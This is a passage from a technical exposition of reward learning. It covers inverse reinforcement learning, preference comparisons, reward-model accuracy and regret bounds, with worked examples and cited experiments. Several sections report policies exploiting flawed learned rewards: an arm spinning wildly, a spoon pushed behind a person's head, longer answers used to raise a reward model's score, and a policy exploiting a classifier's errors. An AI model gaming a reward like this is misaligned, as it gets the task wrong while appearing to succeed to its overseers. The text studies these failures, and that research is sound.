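A reward that also depends on the next state has a different problem, because demonstrations in the old building can't show what the robot should receive for an outcome that never happened there. Skalse and colleagues prove that whatever average reward we choose for each state and action whose effects differ between the two environments, some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly gives exactly those averages in the new environment. In the slipping example, if the robot slips half the time on a new floor, the reward for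 getting through averages 0.5 per attempt, while the reward for slipping averages 2.

Learning algorithms may not usually pick such strange rewards, since a preference for simple rewards may well lead them to the right one. But the demonstrations alone don't guarantee this.

### Where the demonstrator never went

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for a maximum entropy demonstrator, the reward is also completely undetermined in states the demonstrator never visits. Such a demonstrator takes each action at least occasionally, so with unlimited data the only unvisited states are those that no such demonstrator could reach.

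On the parcel robot's grid, the robot could not move the parcel out of its usual corner, so the recordings provide no evidence about the reward in the other 576 states. If an inferred reward predicts well there, that is because of an assumption about the reward's form.

For example, an engineer might assume that the reward is $\theta_1$ for being at the parcel plus $\theta_2$ for being in the north-east corner. In the recordings the two always coincide, so only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9) all fit equally well, although (0, 1) sends the robot to the corner even when the parcel is elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the training loss is flat in exactly the directions that the data can't determine, which here means raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount. An engineer can look for such directions before relying on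 an inferred reward, but this check can't find an explanation that depends on a feature the engineer left out.

A perfect demonstrator also leaves doubt about the reward for places they could have gone but avoided. Suppose the corridor has a side room, and a visit there and back takes two moves. Going straight to the parcel is worth 1 from the corridor. A detour is worth $x + 0.81$, where $x$ is the reward for entering the side room and 0.81 is the value of reaching the parcel two moves later. Since the demonstrator never makes the detour, $x$ must be below 0.19. But it could be slightly below or it could be −1,000, so the recordings don't show whether a visit would be a minor waste of time or a disaster.

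Finding a reward that reproduces the demonstrations achieves little by itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the logarithm of a cloned policy's action probabilities, suitably scaled, is always such a reward. It rewards the robot for doing what the clone would do, so it adds no predictions to the clone's. Inferring a reward is more useful when a few features explain the reward but the policy is complicated. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend cloning when the policy is simpler than the reward.

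### Demonstrations from several environments

One demonstration in the building with the locked door would rule out the corridor reward, since the demonstrator would go west and an agent pursuing that reward would push at the door. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards. The environments have to differ in ways that help distinguish the possible rewards, so a second building with the same doors would add nothing. If an optimal demonstrator acted in environments that covered every possible way for actions to have effects, the reward would be known except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects which behaviour is best.

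Teachers can test an inferred reward by fitting it to demonstrations in some layouts and using it to predict what people will do in others. A reward that merely restates the old policy should predict the wrong actions whenever the new layout calls for different ones. Passing is good evidence that the reward will predict correctly after similar changes of layout, but much weaker evidence that it will do so after other kinds of change.

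### Choosing one reward by assumption

When demonstrations come from only one environment, researchers often fix the reward of one action in every state. Kang proves that this *anchor* determines the whole reward for a maximum entropy demonstrator, if the analyst also knows the demonstrator's policy, the dynamics and the discount. In the classic example, a bus company decides when to replace engines, and the analyst treats the cost of a new engine as known.

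The choice of anchor matters only in a new environment, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original one. Fixing west at zero in the three rooms picks out the parcel reward in the table. Fixing east at zero gives a penalty of 0.09 for going west from the hall and 0.19 for going west from the corridor. Under this second reward function, the robot would push at the locked door, which scores zero, rather than take the 0.09 penalty for going west to get the parcel.

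Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens after someone has chosen an anchor. They used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, and set the anchor on giving no treatment. They inferred a reward in one version of the simulator and used it to plan treatment in another with different dynamics.

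With 2,500 demonstrated episodes, inferring the reward first and then planning gave a mean squared error of 83.4 in the estimated values of patient states. Solving both problems together cut this to 6.7, but the resulting policies were almost equally good, with regrets of 0.171 and 0.168. The experiment also can't show whether the anchor was right. The anchor assumes that giving no treatment always has an immediate value of zero, whether the patient is in septic shock or has nearly recovered.

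Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn how to separate the reward from the shaping instead. It trains a classifier much like GAIL's, but builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a shaping part. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which contains no more information than a perfect clone. The reward can be separated from the shaping only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data.

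### Preferences or mistakes?

All of these methods assume that the analyst knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term *planner* for the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

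Consider a driver who always rolls through stop signs. At least three accounts fit this behaviour perfectly:

- The driver is rational and wants to save time.
- The driver is anti-rational, wants to lose time, and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed rule to roll through.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three such accounts for any deterministic policy. The rational account uses a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The anti-rational account uses the negative of that reward and a planner that always picks the worst action. The fixed-rule account ignores the reward, so the reward can be zero. Watching the driver in more places doesn't help tell the accounts apart, because all three can match the driver's behaviour everywhere.

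Simplicity can't reliably distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program contains enough information to compute the policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three accounts above, so each is nearly as short as the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward also takes only a few lines, so the reversed pair is nearly as simple as the true one.

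The true account is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate accounts are short, assuming a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the true account is longer.

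Every account predicts the same behaviour, so the argument is not a problem for imitation itself. It matters when teachers want something other than what the demonstrator does. Nobody seriously believes the anti-rational account of the driver, but a fourth account, that the driver wants to stop and is careless, is quite plausible. If that account is right, the intended policy is to stop, and a car that copies the driver has learned the wrong policy.

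### Modest assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope of solving the problem. People routinely judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Since observation alone can't justify these judgements, people must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions and enough data will make it possible to infer the reward.

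Suppose people do better by their own reward than they would by acting at random. This weak assumption rules out the anti-rational driver, who does worse, and the driver who wants nothing, for whom all behaviour is equally good. But it does not distinguish the driver who wants to save time from the careless one. To tell them apart, the analyst needs an assumption about when people make mistakes, such as that they overlook signs more often when distracted. If the driver stops whenever a passenger mentions the sign, carelessness looks more likely, although a driver who cares about the passenger's opinion might do the same.

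Some researchers have built several known human tendencies into their models, including steep discounting of short delays and aversion to risk. Others have tried to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that one attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

A model of human error will never be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a small mistake in the model often causes a large error in the inferred reward. They measure this error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward and the true one rank all policies the same way.

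In the standard models, a wrong estimate of the demonstrator's noise does no harm because it only changes the scale of the reward. But if the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are even slightly wrong, the method can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

The three rooms show why. Suppose the demonstrator's discount is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.91. Take any reward that fits, and add 1,000 times the shaping term for the corridor, calculated with 0.91. By the analyst's model the new reward fits equally well. With the true discount, though, the shaping doesn't quite cancel:

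$$1000\,(0.91 - 0.90) = 10.$$

The robot gets a bonus of 10 every time it enters the corridor, far more than the parcel is worth. It will go back and forth between the hall and the corridor forever if it plans with the true discount, but will still fetch the parcel in the original building if it plans with the wrong one.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. Someone who slightly prefers east might go east 50.1% of the time, while someone who slightly prefers west might go east 49.9% of the time. Their rewards are opposites, but telling them apart reliably would take about a million recorded choices. Skalse and Abate prove that in the standard noisy models, any limit on the policy error, however strict, still allows reward errors arbitrarily close to 1.

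These are worst cases. An analyst who prefers small rewards would not add 1,000 times a shaping term, and most demonstrators are not close to indifferent. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which rewards the method considers could avoid some of the bad cases, as long as the true reward is still among them. In experiments that Skalse and Abate discuss in their longer paper, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

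## Learning a reward from preferences between trajectories

A demonstrator who never enters the side room provides little evidence about how bad it would be to go in. Annotators can provide that evidence by comparing a clip of a robot entering the room with other clips. With enough comparisons, an engineer can fit a reward to their choices and train a policy to maximise it.

Engineers usually check a fitted reward by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the clip that people preferred. High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems because, like low held-out error in behaviour cloning, it covers only the kinds of behaviour in the recordings. A policy trained on the reward may behave quite differently.

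### From choices to a reward

The usual method fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. A network assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these rewards. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over all comparisons, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice.

When training a policy on the fitted reward, language model developers often penalise it for moving far from the starting policy. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the penalty is meant to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward.

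Suppose the network gives clip A a total reward of 1.2 and clip B a total reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 69%. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap by about twice as much.

If annotators see the same pair many times and pick A in 90% of cases, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds the other trajectory's by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The size of the learned reward gap therefore depends on how often annotators disagree about which trajectory is better.

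### What unlimited comparisons identify

In theory, comparisons can reveal much more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues consider annotators who compare all possible trajectory segments, of any length, and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known amount of noise. They prove that these comparisons determine the reward of every transition possible in the environment. For example, an annotator could compare a single step with an empty segment, whose total reward is zero. If they pick the step 73% of the time, its reward must be 1.

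In the three-room building, demonstrations could not distinguish a reward for reaching the parcel from a reward for reaching the corridor. One comparison can do so if enough annotators make it. The first clip shows the robot moving from the hall to the corridor, and the second shows it moving from the corridor to the parcel room. Annotators with the parcel reward pick the second clip 73% of the time, and those with the corridor reward pick it 29% of the time. Comparing a clip of the robot getting through with a clip of it slipping would likewise show whether the teachers value getting through or slipping.

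Comparisons of complete runs are less informative. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so every complete run from the hall earns the same total under both. A run that goes straight to the parcel earns 0.9 under either reward, and one that first bumps into the wall earns 0.81. Annotators who see only complete runs from the hall can't tell the two rewards apart, however many runs they compare.

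Even perfect comparisons of short clips leave out transitions that can't happen in the old building, such as walking west from the hall straight into the parcel room. Teachers who want the reward to work in a new building therefore need clips from that building.

These results also depend heavily on the form of the noise. If annotators never make mistakes, they choose A over B every time, whether A's reward is higher by 0.1 or 100, so their choices show only which trajectory has the higher reward, not by how much. Real mistakes may also not follow the assumed pattern. An annotator who hits the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the clips show, would make every gap look like 2.2.

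### Reward collected or quality of decisions?

The procedure above assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected during it, called its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where the clip begins and ends. In their example, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip and escapes a crash with only a scrape in another. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has not hit anything yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

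They propose that people instead judge the quality of the decisions, using each clip's regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return available from a state, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The sum is the expected return lost through the clip's decisions. The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with its negative regret.

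Suppose the parcel robot loses 1 for every step and starts six steps from the parcel. In one clip it takes two steps towards the parcel, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret. The second leaves the robot eight steps away after two steps taken, so it loses 10 in total instead of 6, which is a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

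Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model can fail to recover the best policies in three cases, even with unlimited data. One is when annotators make no mistakes. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, and a gamble gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Annotators rank the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. If annotators did make mistakes, the error rate would in principle reveal the size of the prize, but the mistakes would be very rare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would pick the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11.

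Another case arises when runs can have different lengths. Adding 2 to the reward at every step turns the parcel robot's penalty of 1 into a bonus of 1. The gap between any two clips of equal length stays the same, so the new reward fits the comparisons perfectly, but a robot that maximises it will avoid the parcel forever. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because their annotators can also compare clips of different lengths. Many engineers avoid the problem by making every run last the same number of steps. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically on tasks of varying length without a fix of this kind.

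Finally, clips of a single step can't reveal the discount factor. A reward of 1.5 three steps from now is worth 1.09 today if the discount is 0.9, and 0.77 if it is 0.8, so an agent maximizing discounted reward would wait for it in the first case and take an immediate reward of 1 in the second. Most preference training of language models uses single-step comparisons, because it treats each whole answer as one step. The discount doesn't matter if the task ends with the answer, but it does for an agent that acts over many turns.

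The regret model avoids all three problems. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the optimal actions in every state. However, annotators must recognise optimal behaviour, and they may be unable to on tasks they could not do themselves.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost small amounts along the way. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers. The average test loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model is better, but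 neither model predicts individual choices well.

With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often than the partial-return model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The experimenters had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which otherwise did worse than acting at random.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

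*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested preference learning under unusually good conditions. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program used the true reward to label the comparisons without error, and the reward network could see everything that the true reward depended on.

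The training data came from 324 runs, ranging from expert to completely random. The researchers compared every run with every other, which gave 52,326 preferences. They tested the fitted reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success when trained on the fitted reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
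|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the *fitted* reward to check whether reinforcement learning had failed to maximise a good reward. On the feeding task, the policy trained on the fitted reward scored 277 and the far more successful one scored 124. The bad policy also scored higher on the other two tasks, so the problem was the reward and not a failure to maximise it.

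The same check gave the opposite result on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run. Under the reward fitted to the largest dataset, the policy trained on that reward scored 191 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. The fitted reward therefore ranked the two policies correctly, and the fault was in the policy training.

On the feeding task, the fitted reward had learned the wrong rule about the spoon. In most of the recorded runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so two rules fitted almost equally well. One rewards a small distance between the spoon and the mouth, and the other rewards moving the spoon as far as possible in the direction of the mouth. Both rules give −10 for a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 for a spoon at the mouth, but for a spoon 20 cm beyond the mouth, the first gives −20 and the second gives +20. The network had learned something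 close to the second rule, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

On the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the recordings, where speeds were modest, spinning speed correlated slightly with reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. The trained policy then spun the arm far faster than in any recording, and at those speeds the small weight produced a large reward. The problem couldn't show up on the test pairs because they came from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs.

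Removing irrelevant inputs such as spinning speed greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the network's error there was in how it used a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Less favourable conditions often made the policies worse without lowering the reward's accuracy. With two kinds of simulated annotator noise, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were much worse. In one comparison, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

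Hiding relevant inputs from the reward network also hurt performance. In a version of the feeding task where the fitted reward worked well, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward network had no information about the food, the success rate fell to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so it was necessary for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

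### Looking for the fault

An engineer usually has no true reward to compare the fitted reward against, but can still measure the fitted reward's accuracy on the trained policy's own behaviour. Annotators compare the policy's runs with the older recordings, and the engineer checks whether the fitted reward agrees with their preferences. On the feeding task, the fitted reward would fail badly on pairs that included a run behind the head, however accurate it was on the original test set.

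Tien and colleagues found a similar pattern with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. In the states used to fit the reward, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). In the states that the trained policies visited, the reward learned from noisy labels was further from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

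A *saliency map* can show what is wrong with a learned reward. It gives the slope of the reward with respect to each input, which is how much the reward changes when that input changes slightly. In the feeding task, the slope for the spoon's position should change sign once the spoon passes the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant. The engineer also needs to check how much each input varies, because the slope for spinning speed looked harmless until the arm began to spin. Saliency maps work best when each input has a clear meaning, which individual pixels lack.

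The engineer can also measure how far the policy has moved from the recordings by training a classifier to tell its states from the recorded ones. Tien and colleagues estimated this divergence on the feeding task at 4.7 when the reward network's input included information about the food and 45.7 when it did not. A large shift is a reason to watch the new behaviour, but it does not prove the reward is wrong, since a policy that outperforms every recorded run will also reach new states.

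Retraining with different random seeds can reveal that the data fit more than one goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes an agent that crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water coincides with success. With some seeds, the model learned a reward for reaching the goal, and with others it learned one for keeping the water still. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, the average return over five seeds was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. However, agreement between seeds would not have shown that the reward was right, because every run might have learned the same wrong goal.

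### Collecting fresh comparisons

The obvious remedy is to show annotators runs of the new policy and retrain the reward on their answers. Annotators will prefer a run that feeds the person to one that moves the spoon behind the person's head. The fitted reward scores the feeding run 124 and the other 277, so it assigns almost no probability to that preference, and even one such comparison would add a very large loss.

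Tien and colleagues tried adding fresh comparisons during training, but it did not work. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward's accuracy stayed high. The policy may have found a new flaw each time the reward improved, or the new runs may have been too few to outweigh the old ones, but the experiment does not show which. Fresh comparisons are still the most direct way to discover that a reward has failed, even if they don't always repair it.

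Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the recorded states. They estimated the departure with a fixed classifier, and the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well, which made the results worse.

Chen and colleagues choose comparisons more carefully instead of collecting new runs. Their method estimates how much ranking each recorded run would reduce uncertainty about the reward, asks people about the most informative one, and inserts it into a single ordered list. With the same number of questions, this raised the average return on the lava task from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer seeds learned the wrong goal. The average was higher than with the standard method on all six tasks, though only slightly on some. With five seeds per task, the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method can't help if none of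 the recorded runs separates the two goals.

### Does accuracy predict a better language model?

Language model developers call the fitted reward a *reward model* and often choose one by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Whether this is a good way to choose depends on how they use the reward model.

A simple use of a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This is strong evidence that a reward model's accuracy matters when it chooses among answers from a fixed language model.

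Accuracy was much less informative when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 led to similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to poor results because they had started from a different language model than the one being trained. A developer who downloaded the top-scoring reward model could therefore end up with a worse language model.

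One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers the same way, but the second barely pushes the language model towards the better one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the rewards for a model's likely answers vary little, even if the ranking is perfect. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores improved the language model more slowly than several less accurate ones did. With enough training, though, the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner and sometimes began to do harm.

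Razin and colleagues also found a large difference between reward models' accuracy on benchmark answers and on the language model's own answers. A reward model trained only on existing answers judged 76% of pairs of existing answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model. One trained only on the language model's own answers scored 63% on existing answers and 66% on the language model's own. Reward models that did well on the benchmark answers but poorly on the language model's own tended to produce worse results.

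*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best answer deserves 1, a mediocre but much more common answer deserves 0.8, and the rest deserve −1. With correct rewards, the language model first learns to give the mediocre answer nearly all the time, and then takes a very long time to discover the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the language model moves directly to the best answer. An accuracy score does not distinguish this error from harmful ones.

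The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring errors unlikely to do harm usually raised the correlation, but never above 0.4. Like Razin and colleagues, they used another reward model in place of people's true preferences. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers instead.

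Larger reward models may be harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter model kept answer length much more stable. A reward model's benchmark accuracy generally tracked its quality, but higher accuracy did not always lead to a better language model.

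A reward model can also make the right choice for the wrong reasons. Some reward models write out an explanation before choosing, which lets researchers check their reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, using each to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily for both copies, but on separate tests one kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

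The two reward models differed much more in their explanations than in their accuracy. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained by such a judge could earn more reward by adding bullet points. When the reward model that led to the collapse chose correctly, its explanation missed the main reason in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other model.

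Two reward models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained reward models to match the reference explanations as well as the choices, and this led to better language models than training on the choices alone. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. A written explanation may also differ from what determined the choice.

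## Bounding how much worse the agent does than intended

Teachers may not need to know the exact reward. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under every reward the demonstrations make plausible also does so under the intended reward, if that reward is among them. An engineer can therefore try to calculate an upper limit on the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and keeps requesting demonstrations until this limit is low enough.

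### Worst cases and likely cases

The simplest bound assumes the worst about the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the left lane or being in a collision, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Then the agent can fall short of the demonstrator by at most the largest difference between them in any one feature's discounted total.

Brown and Niekum compared this worst-case limit with their own, which gives more weight to rewards that fit the demonstrations. They recorded 100 steps of safe driving on a simulated highway, with random lane changes, and calculated both limits for three policies:

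| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case limit | Brown and Niekum's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case limit ranks the safest policy as the most dangerous because that policy's choice of lane differs so much from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator changed lanes freely but never hit anyone, so rewards based on collisions fit the recording much better than rewards based on lanes. Brown and Niekum's limit accounts for this difference in fit and ranks the policies correctly.

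### Sampling rewards and measuring the loss

Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum treat all weights as equally plausible.
2. Calculate how likely the demonstrated actions would be under each reward. The demonstrator takes an action with probability proportional to $e^{cQ}$, where $Q$ is the action's value under the best policy and $c$ is how reliable the demonstrator is.
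3. Draw rewards at random in proportion to prior plausibility times likelihood. This distribution is the *posterior*.
4. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and calculate the agent's regret.
5. Sort the regrets and take a high percentile, with a margin for the limited number of samples.

In the earlier example with weights of $\theta_1$ on the parcel and $\theta_2$ on the north-east corner, the recordings determined only their sum. Suppose that neither weight is negative, they add up to 1, and a run ends at either place. Then every split between them is equally plausible.

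Now put the robot in the centre and the parcel against the middle of the west wall. The parcel is two moves away and the corner is four, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ they are worth $0.9\,\theta_1$ and $0.73\,\theta_2$. If $\theta_1$ is 0.7, a robot that goes to the parcel has no regret. If $\theta_1$ is 0.21, it earns 0.19 when it could have earned 0.58, so its regret is 0.39. Ten sampled rewards might give these regrets, in order:

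0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.04, 0.19, 0.39, 0.53, 0.65

The natural estimate of the 90th percentile is the ninth smallest of the ten values, 0.53, but it could be too low by chance. Each sample has a 90% chance of falling below the true 90th percentile, so there is a 35% chance that all ten do. Even the largest value is therefore an upper limit on the 90th percentile with only 65% confidence. With 29 independent samples, the largest value is an upper limit with 95% confidence. With 100, the fifth largest value is enough for that confidence.

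The limit is high even though this robot does exactly what its teachers want, because the recordings provide no evidence that it does. One new recording could provide that evidence. If a very reliable demonstrator goes from the centre to the parcel at the west wall, only values of $\theta_1$ above about 0.45 still fit the recordings, and the robot's regret in this situation is zero under all of them.

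Brown and Niekum tested their 95th-percentile limit on regret in 200 random grid worlds. The limit averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. An older formula that doesn't account for which rewards are likely would require 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 0.94.

The guarantee depends on the assumed reliability $c$. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, values of $c$ up to 10 gave accurate limits, but at $c = 50$ the limit was often below the true regret because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices. The 95% confidence accounts only for error from drawing a limited number of samples, not for error from a wrong model of the demonstrator.

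### Deciding when to stop demonstrating

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses such a limit to tell teachers when they can stop giving demonstrations. Since the scale of a reward is arbitrary, it divides the regret by the gap in performance between the best policy and one that acts at random. A score of 0 is the best possible, and 1 is no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once the limit on this score falls below a threshold that the teachers choose, such as 0.3.

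They compared this rule with two simpler ones, one that stops when the learned policy no longer changes and one that stops when the policy correctly predicts every held-out demonstration. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the regret rule was almost always right about whether the robot had learned enough, and it used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The rule based on an unchanging policy was much less accurate. A policy can stop changing just because several demonstrations in a row contain the same information.

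Eleven people then taught simulated robots, with the threshold at 0.3. On the grid, the regret rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states, compared with 45% for the unchanging-policy rule and 64% for the held-out rule. In the driving task, the figures for the same three rules were 25%, 69% and 60%, respectively. People also rated the regret rule's policies slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

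Under the rule, the robot wrongly declared that it had learned enough in under 5% of cases in simulation, as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Letting the robot ask for a demonstration in the state where its possible regret was highest reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a further 13%.

All of these tests used rewards built from features already on the robot's list, so they can't show what happens when the teachers care about something missing from it. If the only features are the parcel and the corner, the robot may declare that it has learned enough without having learned that its teachers want it to avoid the walkway.

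### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

An engineer who has learned a reward could also ask how far it is from the intended one. Training a policy on the learned reward and watching how it behaves can mislead, because a wrong reward can lead to the right behaviour until the environment changes, as the corridor reward did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) instead compare the two rewards directly in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

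Simply comparing their numbers would not work, because potential shaping and changes of scale alter the numbers without changing the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, removes these differences first:

1. Adjust each reward to cancel any shaping. With $S$ and $S'$ as random states and $A$ as a random action, the adjusted reward is

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

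2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a wide range of transitions. Correlation ignores scale, so this step also normalises the rewards.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

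$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

under the true reward $R$. Here $D$ is the EPIC distance, $\lVert R\rVert$ is the overall size of the true reward, and $K$ is larger when the sampled transitions poorly cover the ones that good policies use. The limit falls to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. If the engineer samples transitions uniformly, $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 1.44 million on the parcel robot's grid.

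### Why EPIC can miss a reversed goal

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's guarantee measures regret relative to the size of the reward, not to how much the agent's choices can affect the return. They prove that EPIC does not bound regret as a fraction of the gap in return between the best and worst policies.

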